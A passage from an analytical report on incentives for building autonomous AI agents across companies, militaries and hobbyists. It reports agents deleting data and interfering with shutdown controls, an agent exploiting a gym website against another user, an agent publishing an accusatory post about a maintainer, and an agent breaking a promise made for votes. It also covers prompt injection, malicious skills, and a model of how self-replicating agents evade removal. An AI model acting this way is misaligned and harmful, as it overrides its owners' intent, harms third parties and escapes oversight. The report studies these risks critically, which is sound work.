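Counts of agent incidents also vary enormously. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 since 2022, according to ITWeb. In some of them, agents deleted files and databases without permission, broke into computer systems, made financial transactions or interfered with shutdown controls. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, using publicly reported cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend. Digital Trends cites unnamed sources who claim that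 companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but some of those are routine security tests.

These counts can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in total. They are more useful for showing how slowly information reaches outsiders. In Manifold's sample, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the cause, and 12% with the exact model and version.

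### Whether a company would sell open-ended agency

The best commercial argument for open-ended agency is that a developer that charges by the token earns nothing from an agent that has finished its work, but would keep earning from one that kept finding new projects. Competition might also erode limits on agents. If customers found approval requests annoying, a company could win them over with an agent that asked less often, and then with one that chose more of its own tasks.

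But the customer has to pay for those extra projects. Suppose a customer spends $1,000 a month on tasks it has assigned, and an agent that chose its own projects would use another $1,000 worth of tokens. If the developer keeps 40% of that as profit, it gains $400 a month. If unwanted bills and mistakes also lead 5% of such customers to cancel each month, and each would have brought $10,000 in future profit, the developer loses an average of $500 per customer each month. It would then do better to sell an agent that stops when it finishes its assigned tasks. The break-even point is a 4% monthly cancellation rate.

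Open-ended agency would be worth selling if the agent's own projects were good enough that customers would gladly pay for them. Even then, the seller could get most of the benefit from delegated autonomy, by letting the agent propose projects for the customer to choose from or by giving it a standing task with a monthly budget and a list of permitted actions. Business customers would probably prefer this because they need to know what they are paying for and who authorised the work. Sellers of business agents already let customers set triggers and permissions, which suggests that those customers want some control.

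Companies therefore have a strong reason to sell agents with broader tasks and fewer approvals, but little reason to sell agents with no fixed task at all. In practice, an agent sold with a large budget and an instruction as broad as "increase sales" could differ little from an agent with no fixed task. A small firm with few assets might go further, since it could collect fees for a year and close if something went wrong.

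The commercial case is stronger for internal use. Choosing a good research question can be worth far more to a frontier developer than saving a few hours of coding, and the developer would keep much of the gain. It would also have no customers to object if an agent chose a strange project. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says people would supervise it. If agents become better than people at choosing research questions, a developer whose agents still have to wait for a person to choose will work more slowly than one whose agents don't.

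## Armed forces and intelligence services

When an anti-ship missile comes over the horizon, a ship's crew may have only a minute or two to stop it. Since the 1980s, navies have therefore used guns that can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Each gun has one fixed job, which is far from open-ended agency. But navies use these guns because a person would take too long, and an AI developer might let its agents choose their own research questions for the same reason.

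### Why armed forces want autonomy

Armed forces also want systems that can keep working without communications. If the enemy jams a remotely piloted drone's radio link, the drone becomes useless unless software on board can finish the attack. A submarine, or an AI agent hidden in a foreign computer network, risks revealing itself whenever it sends a message home.

Autonomy also reduces the number of operators needed. Flying 1,000 drones takes 1,000 pilots on duty if each drone needs a pilot's full attention, but only 50 on average if each needs a pilot for 5% of its flight. The reduction is smaller in battle, when many drones are likely to need help at the same moment.

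Fear of a rival's lead adds to the pressure. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for making the US military "AI-first". In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells commanders to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the race model, teams with high enmity reason this way because they consider defeat about as bad as disaster.

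Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) make a fuller argument for moving first in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* They expect agents to revise war plans in seconds, whereas Western staffs work in 24-to-72-hour cycles, and they think a country that fell behind might never catch up. They acknowledge that two of them are executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. They offer no test results, and history gives some reason to doubt that an early lead is permanent. Hegseth named his drive for autonomous weapons Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. But France won the war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

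### Why commanders want control

Officers are responsible for what their units do, and the law of war requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, which they can't do without some idea of how a weapon will behave. CSIS warns that if an AI planning system contributes to a failed mission, responsibility may be spread among the engineers who chose its data, the commander who set its limits and the institution that approved it. Junior officers may also hesitate to question what the system recommends.

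Automated weapons can kill people on their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries, which were largely automated, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

The break-even rule for human review shows when automatic fire is worth this danger. Suppose a ship carries 300 people, and its software classifies an approaching object as a missile. If the object is a missile, waiting for a person to confirm the classification raises the chance of losing everyone aboard the ship by 5 percentage points, or 15 lives on average. If the object is really an airliner carrying 200 people, a person would notice nine times out of ten, so automatic fire kills 180 more people on average. Automatic fire therefore saves lives overall only if more than 92% of the objects classified as missiles are missiles. The share may be that high during an attack,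 but probably not in a busy shipping lane in peacetime. People also make this mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

False alarms could also start or widen a war. Jensen and colleagues imagine a logistics agent detecting that iron, copper and coal prices resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. An intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but a planning agent alerts officers and prompts other AI systems to begin national-level countermeasures. The article presents this as a success. But suppose such a system checks once a day, never misses real preparations for war and raises a false alarm on only 1% of days. If a rival is preparing an attack on one day in 10,000, about 100 alarms will be false for every real one. A false alarm wastes some time if it only reaches an officer, but if it triggers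 countermeasures, the rival may see them as preparation for war and its own agents may respond.

### Freedom within a mission

Armed forces have good reason to give AI agents wide freedom within a mission, but little reason to give them open-ended agency. Many armies already give their officers this kind of freedom under "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. An army may want a drone that can find its own way to a bridge, but not one that decides which country to attack. A government would also fear that a weapon able to choose its own goals might turn against it.

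Freedom within a mission could come close to open-ended agency in two situations. The first is when a system is out of contact and can't receive an order to stop. Delegated autonomy requires that a person can end the task. A small drone will stop within hours when its battery runs out, but an agent on a foreign server has no such limit, so its makers would have to give it an expiry date. The second is when a system has a standing mission such as "protect the fleet" or "watch this government", which, like "make money", has no natural end. Intelligence services are especially likely to give such instructions because they spy in peacetime as well as in war.

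The limits differ among planning software, weapons and cyber operations.

| Type of system | What it might do without approval | What usually ends the task | Covered by the main US directive on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Compare plans and propose changes | An officer's decision | Generally not, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Weapon | Find, select and attack targets | Impact, an empty battery or a recall order | Yes |
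| Cyber agent | Search networks, copy data or disrupt computers | An operator's order or discovery by defenders | No |

### Planning and battle management

Hegseth's January strategy lists seven projects. One, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it, so the project could produce anything from software that advises an officer to software that carries out parts of an attack. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a third develops agents for office work.

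The strategy also requires AI suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and it lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. These rules concern how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI rather than how much freedom each system has, but shorter testing leaves commanders less able to predict what an agent will do.

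Evidence about safeguards inside these programmes is thin. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign because it means the teams checked for them. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole programme, and some were at an early stage.

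The Pentagon has kept human review in some areas. Since September, its software development rules have required a person to approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Checking code before use is far less of a disadvantage in combat than checking each action during a battle.

China is pursuing similar aims under the name "intelligentised warfare", although outsiders know less about its programmes. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers claimed that it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. If officers then took an hour to choose among the results, the whole process would be about 48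 times faster rather than 3,600. Reuters also described a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously. Such research claims and product launches show the aims of Chinese institutions, but they are weak evidence that Chinese units can use these systems.

### Weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to all the US armed services. Vincent reports that its leaders aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command himself, but some of the spending powers Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery,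 combat vehicles and supply boats by the 2028 fiscal year. Supply boats do not need to select targets, so this list is a poor measure of how many machines will decide whom to attack.

Much of this planning draws on the war in Ukraine. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People still pilot most of them, so the figure is weak evidence of what autonomy contributes. Autonomy has been most useful in the last part of the flight, where jamming is often worst. A pilot selects a target, and software then keeps the drone on course even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

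This is a large gain from a small amount of autonomy, since a person still chooses the target. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Cables therefore weaken the argument that drones need autonomy in case they lose communications, at least over short distances. They don't reduce the number of pilots needed, so the shortage of pilots may be a more lasting reason for autonomy.

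### Cyber operations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

These figures describe autonomy delegated on a large scale, with people choosing the targets and deciding when to move on to the next stage. If the 10–20% of the work that people did would have taken 10–20% of the time without AI, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to between five and ten times. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so people had to check its results. The estimates come from Anthropic alone, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little evidence for others to verify them.

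The case also shows that a state doesn't need to build its own agent. The group used a commercial product, and Anthropic closed the group's accounts after it detected the campaign. An intelligence service that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have no supplier to monitor it or cut off its access.

### Rules on military autonomy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. The directive allows such weapons without requiring a person to approve each attack. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous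 weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added procedures and a flowchart but no major new limits.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes. One aim, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and their allies, for example by shortening tests. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

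The directive focuses on weapons, which leaves a gap for software that finds the target, recommends the attack and chooses which unit should fire. A person who then presses the button may add little judgement. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules for autonomous weapons. This would close much of the gap, but it could also subject routine planning software to reviews designed for missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

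International rules are weaker still. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, the United States and Russia had a requirement that a person verify targets selected by AI removed from the draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post. They also had the requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed. An agent that chose its own goals would have found the predictability requirement especially hard to meet. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can block a stricter text. The law of war still applies to every attack, but a court would usually examine an unlawful attack only after people had died.

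The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A European army could therefore build an agent for its own use without meeting any of the Act's requirements. The Act's ordinary rules still apply to a product that is also sold for civilian use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

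Suppliers can set their own limits, as Anthropic tried to do. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and insisted that September on access for "all lawful uses". In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, barring military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

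The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the many military suppliers that develop weapons therefore couldn't rely on Claude. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition, but he may have meant the company's ordinary terms rather than its final offer.

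Anthropic argues that openly stated limits aren't sabotage, and that Hegseth was punishing it for its views on AI safety. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law.

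The judges differed over what counts as manipulation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after deployment (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law doesn't cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority's reading would apply very widely, since almost any software company trains, updates or restricts its product.

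Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

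Whoever wins, a supplier's terms are a limited restraint on a state. An armed force has a sound reason to avoid depending on a company that might refuse a task during a war, but it can usually buy another model. Annett and Giordano (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon was already planning in January to use Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its classified networks. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Refusing is also expensive for the supplier: Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the amount. Terms of use would restrain the Pentagon much more if all the leading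 developers insisted on the same ones, but a designation like this gives each developer a reason not to insist.

### How a secret agent could spread

A state that builds a military agent has good reason never to publish it. Rivals who studied it would learn how to deceive it, and defenders would fix the weaknesses that a cyber agent exploited. But an agent can reach outsiders even if nobody decides to release it.

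Thieves have exposed secret state software before. The US National Security Agency kept a hacking tool called EternalBlue secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within three months, other hackers had used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which disabled computers around the world. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. An agent built on a commercial or open-weight model might be easier to steal than one built on a secret model, because the thief would need only the harness, which is much smaller than the model.

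Contractors give thieves more places to steal from, and their staff take knowledge to new employers. The Pentagon's January strategy requires AI systems to have interfaces documented well enough for other companies to replace parts without the original contractor's help. This reduces dependence on one supplier but gives more people a detailed understanding of each system. MeriTalk describes software rules that require Pentagon offices to share custom code for reuse, sometimes publicly, though some classified and national security software is exempt.

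Capture on the battlefield mainly threatens small systems. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board, so an enemy who recovers the wreck may be able to extract the model. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft that it said were copies. A planning agent that runs in a distant data centre is safer from capture.

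Once an army has shown that an agent works, others know that building one is worthwhile, and they can imitate it without access to the original by starting from public models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. A copied or imitated agent would come without the officers, approved targets and rules of engagement that limited the original, so software with only delegated autonomy in an army could have far more freedom elsewhere.

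## Open-source developers, hobbyists and other non-commercial builders

One programmer can write a harness in a few weeks and connect it to a model that a company spent years developing. Hobbyists, researchers and volunteers can therefore build agents without a company's money or a state's authority. They have no customers who might cancel and no commander who answers for the result, so what they build depends largely on what they want.

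### Why people build agents without being paid

| Motive | What the builder wants | Is open-ended agency itself the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | An agent that does chores | No |
| Reputation | Something that impresses other programmers | Only if autonomy attracts attention |
| Curiosity | To see what an agent does when left alone | Often |
| Research | Evidence about how agents behave | Sometimes, usually in a test environment |
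| Belief in user control | Software that obeys its owner instead of a company | No |
| Belief that AI should be free | An agent that obeys nobody | Yes |
| Token speculation | A story that raises the price of a cryptocurrency | Only the appearance of it |
| Crime | Money or damage that is hard to trace | No, though an agent that is hard to stop would help |

Most builders have more than one of these motives. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger made the personal assistant OpenClaw because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed, according to OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation. He also wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that his goal in exploring AI was "to have fun and inspire people".

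People can easily confuse the two beliefs about freedom. OpenClaw's slogan, "Your agent, your machine, your rules", refers to the owner's freedom, which the owner would lose if the agent chose its own goals. Someone who thinks AI systems should be free wants the agent to be independent of its owner too. Of the motives in the table, only this belief and some kinds of curiosity and research are reasons to want open-ended agency for its own sake.

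Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect some developers to release independent agents purely as experiments, and compare these developers to the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free operating system. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web to help physicists share documents, and Richard Stallman started GNU because he believed users should be free to change their software. Still, these projects show that people will give away influential software for many reasons. Bitcoin is the closest precedent, because its creator disappeared and the network kept running.

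### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT was one of the first language-model agents to attract a large audience. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video-game company, published it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 divided the goals into smaller tasks, and AutoGPT worked through them in a loop, searching the web and editing files. AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, and in October Richards's company raised $12 million from investors.

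AutoGPT normally asked for approval before each step, but users could turn this off. Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, someone turned it off to create ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, manipulate people and attain immortality. A person chose these goals, but they were broad enough to give ChaosGPT something close to open-ended agency. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about humanity on Twitter.

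ChaosGPT achieved little partly because GPT-4 was bad at long tasks. AutoGPT often forgot what it had done and repeated the same step. Errors also accumulated because the agent relied on its own earlier output. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 20-step plan 36% of the time and a 100-step plan 0.6% of the time.

The agent also had no access to anything dangerous. Reading about nuclear weapons didn't give it uranium, and a Twitter account gave it little power over people. Somebody also had to pay for every step, and a long run would have been expensive for a joke. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens. At those rates, a step that used 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would have cost 21 cents, and 1,000 such steps would have cost $210.

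ChaosGPT is weak evidence about what a destructive agent could do today, since newer models make fewer mistakes and cost less. It is better evidence that when anyone can download an agent, someone may give it a terrible goal for fun. In this case, the agent's incompetence protected the public more than its maker's restraint did.

### How OpenClaw grew

Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay. The software went through several names, including Clawdbot, which Steinberger dropped after Anthropic complained that the name infringed its trademark. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. OpenClaw is only a harness, so the user must connect it to a hosted model or to an open-weight model on the same machine.

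By mid-February 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week, according to iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, describes it as the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Moltbook, a social network for agents, also increased interest in the project.

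These figures measure attention better than use. OpenClaw's foundation has claimed 4.5 million new installations a week, or 234 million a year at that rate, but many are probably repeats or tests. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* jokes that its writer has killed off more OpenClaw agents than Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s.

Volunteers ran OpenClaw at first, and *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes them trying to keep up with its demands. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project. He wrote that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that this didn't excite him because he had already spent 13 years building a company. By the summer, the foundation was an American non-profit with ten named full-time staff, and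 the University of Michigan was its largest donor.

The foundation describes OpenClaw as open and independent, but it has close ties to OpenAI. OpenAI is a major donor and supplies computing for the models, and Steinberger leads a team there while still making OpenClaw's main technical decisions. However, OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, so OpenAI couldn't take existing versions away. Microsoft, Nvidia, Xiaomi and LG have already used this freedom to build products on OpenClaw, so within months a hobbyist's decision to release an agent had affected what large companies sold.

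Steinberger's case only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. He had no rival to beat and released the agent because he thought it was useful and fun, but he also gained a reputation and a job at a leading laboratory.

Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, automations and security. New users could connect OpenClaw to an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and several people could share a session with the same agent. According to TechSpot (2026), the release contained more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, about half of everything the project had ever merged. OpenClaw says the previous release came out nearly seven weeks earlier. If the project merged most of those changes in that time, it accepted more than 300 a day, and people can hardly have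 studied each one closely. Another release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

### What OpenClaw can access and what went wrong

OpenClaw's usefulness depends on its permissions. To find a receipt and send it to a relative, for example, it needs to read the owner's email and send messages in the owner's name. Owners may also give it access to their files, calendar, passwords and smart-home controls. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) describes this as privileged access, the security term for access through an account with much wider powers than an ordinary user's.

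An attacker who takes over the agent gains all of these powers. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the owner. Xataka reports that as many as 42,000 copies of OpenClaw were exposed to the internet at one time, and that one flaw let an attacker take control of a personal installation with a single click.

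OpenClaw's skills are another weakness. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular task, and anyone can publish one. The company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's store and found that 341 of them (12%) were malicious. The project later began scanning skills with help from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service.

But criminals kept trying, and in June Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that the latest batch included two programs that steal information from Mac computers. Popularity doesn't prove that a skill is safe either. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied skills for AI agents and only later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, though not every download necessarily led to a theft.

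Attackers can also compromise trusted add-ons. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes a September attack on a plugin that improves OpenClaw's memory. Someone published three malicious versions, apparently from a hijacked account. A program hidden in them ran when OpenClaw started and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. The plugin also exposed the user's prompts to the attacker.

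One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned early on that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Version 2.0 was easier for those people to install. According to The Register, it still didn't turn on by default the sandbox that isolates untrusted code from the rest of the computer. Steinberger wrote in February that an agent his mother could use would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

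Some agents caused trouble without any attacker. The programmer Willison (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that offered a small change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In August, Willison quoted another OpenClaw agent that was trying to move its owner up the waiting list on an Australian gym's website. The agent found that the site didn't check who was cancelling a booking, tested this on the person at the top of the list, and reported that the cancellation "actually went through".

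In the gym case, the agent overstepped while pursuing its owner's task, as the companies' agents did in most of the 2026 incidents. The case of Jack Luo, a student, came closer to open-ended agency. He told his agent to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents, and later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. Luo's instruction, like "make money", set no clear task or end point, so the agent chose a project of its own, though he hadn't meant to give it so much freedom.

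### Agents that pay for themselves

An OpenClaw agent stops when its owner turns off the computer or stops paying for the model. Qu and colleagues study what they call self-sovereign agents, which could run without an owner. Such an agent earns and spends its own resources, works without continuing human involvement, survives the loss of any one computer, and adapts when conditions change. A self-funding agent, by contrast, only has to pay its own bills. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence.

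| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and accounts that a person provides | Close the program or withdraw the accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its host or close the account it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself elsewhere | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code | The same, but against an agent that adapts |

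An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers its total costs, including the model, other tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose an agent earns $12 a day and costs $10 a day to run. It saves $2 a day and needs 50 days to save $100. If its running cost falls by half, it saves $7 a day and needs about 14 days. A small change in cost therefore matters a great deal to an agent close to breaking even.

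The agent's profit is also sensitive to falling prices. Competing agents would also become cheaper to run and could charge less. If the agent's earnings and costs both fell by half, it would earn $6 a day, spend $5 and need 100 days to save $100. If the original agent's earnings fell by 20% with no change in cost, it would lose 40 cents a day.

For level 3, Qu and colleagues propose that a family of copies persists if new copies start faster than people remove them. This condition isn't quite sufficient, because a small family can die out by bad luck. In a simple model where each copy starts new ones at rate a and people remove each copy at a lower rate b, the chance that a family of n copies eventually dies out is:

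(b / a)^n

If copying is twice as fast as removal, a population that starts with one agent has a 50% chance of dying out, but one that starts with five has only a 3% chance. Defenders would therefore gain much more from acting while there are few copies.

Even a level 4 agent might not choose its own highest goals. Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developer sets a permanent objective, such as earning money or surviving. In practice, an objective that broad nearly grants open-ended agency. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue might find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, whatever its developer intended.

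A developer who wants to profit has a reason not to make the agent fully independent. They can share one wallet with all the copies, or take part of each copy's surplus. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear before agents that keep all their money. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the copies by withdrawing their funds. People who want an agent to be free, or who want no connection to it, are more likely to give up the income and the control.

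### What existing attempts achieved

No fully self-sovereign agent existed when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The main obstacle was that an agent had to earn enough to cover its own costs. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Newer models probably do better, but an agent can lose money even on a job it finishes. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measured revenue and costs together. Agents also lose track of long tasks, and changing their own methods sometimes makes them worse at things they could already do.

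Claims of success often leave out the costs. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post in which a man says his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One model developer advertises a running cost of about a dollar an hour. At that price, running the agent around the clock would have used up about $168 of the $200, before any other expenses. A person also built the agent and presumably set up the accounts that received the money.

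Cryptocurrency projects have earned far more, but people did much of the essential work. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey launched in 2024, had its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Its holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper after it promoted a coin based on one of its jokes. But a stranger had created the coin, and human speculators drove up its price. According to press reports, Ayrey also approved the chatbot's posts and looked after its wallet. Truth Terminal supplied the personality and the publicity, which is much less than running a business requires.

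Spore.fun, another project from 2024, went further by letting agents reproduce and compete. It followed the popular ElizaOS, a harness for agents with cryptocurrency wallets. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects depend on issuing joke coins, so one change in a platform's rules could end their income. The income is also unreliable because people who buy a coin hoping its price will rise aren't paying for the agent's work, and will leave when a more exciting coin appears. These projects are therefore better evidence that people enjoy betting on autonomous agents than that agents can support themselves.

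### An experiment with agents that had to earn their keep

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would trade, lend and form political alliances without being told to. They created 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents based on either OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent began with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. An agent that ran out was removed. Each world offered three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, for up to 25 days.

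In 12 main worlds, agents elected a leader. The leader assigned the puzzles in half of these worlds but was only a figurehead in the others, where the system assigned them at random. Agents transferred energy 86 times across the 12 worlds, but never in two of them. Of the 34 transfers to agents without enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave them enough to cover it. In a separate world without puzzles, agents talked and voted but never gave each other energy.

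Leaders with real power made the worlds more unequal. Zhang and Shang found that inequality in energy and in access to puzzles was 0.085 higher when the leader assigned the work, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality. But there were fewer days with no puzzles assigned, and the longest periods of exclusion were shorter. Agents also bargained for votes. One promised another a puzzle for its vote, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

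The agents were bad at supporting themselves. In the main worlds they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Daily charges and model calls came to about 3,840 units, roughly four times what they earned, so they lasted an average of only 11 days. The puzzles offered 70 units a day and six agents used about 29, so there was enough work to support them, but they solved too few puzzles.

Removing an instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents rescued one another. When energy no longer affected whether agents could continue, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds, though the agents still competed for puzzles. Agents may therefore respond to the consequences of running out of energy even if nobody tells them to stay alive. However, the researchers had supplied the elections, the transfers and the paid work, so the agents invented strategies only within an existing economy,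 and none had to find a real customer or pay a real bill. The study also had few worlds, and its main result only just met the statistical threshold that Zhang and Shang had set in advance (p = 0.025).

### What these builders depend on

Non-commercial groups rarely have the money to train a leading model, so they depend on companies for the model and often for computing power and accounts.

| Need | Usual source | Alternative |
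|---|---|---|
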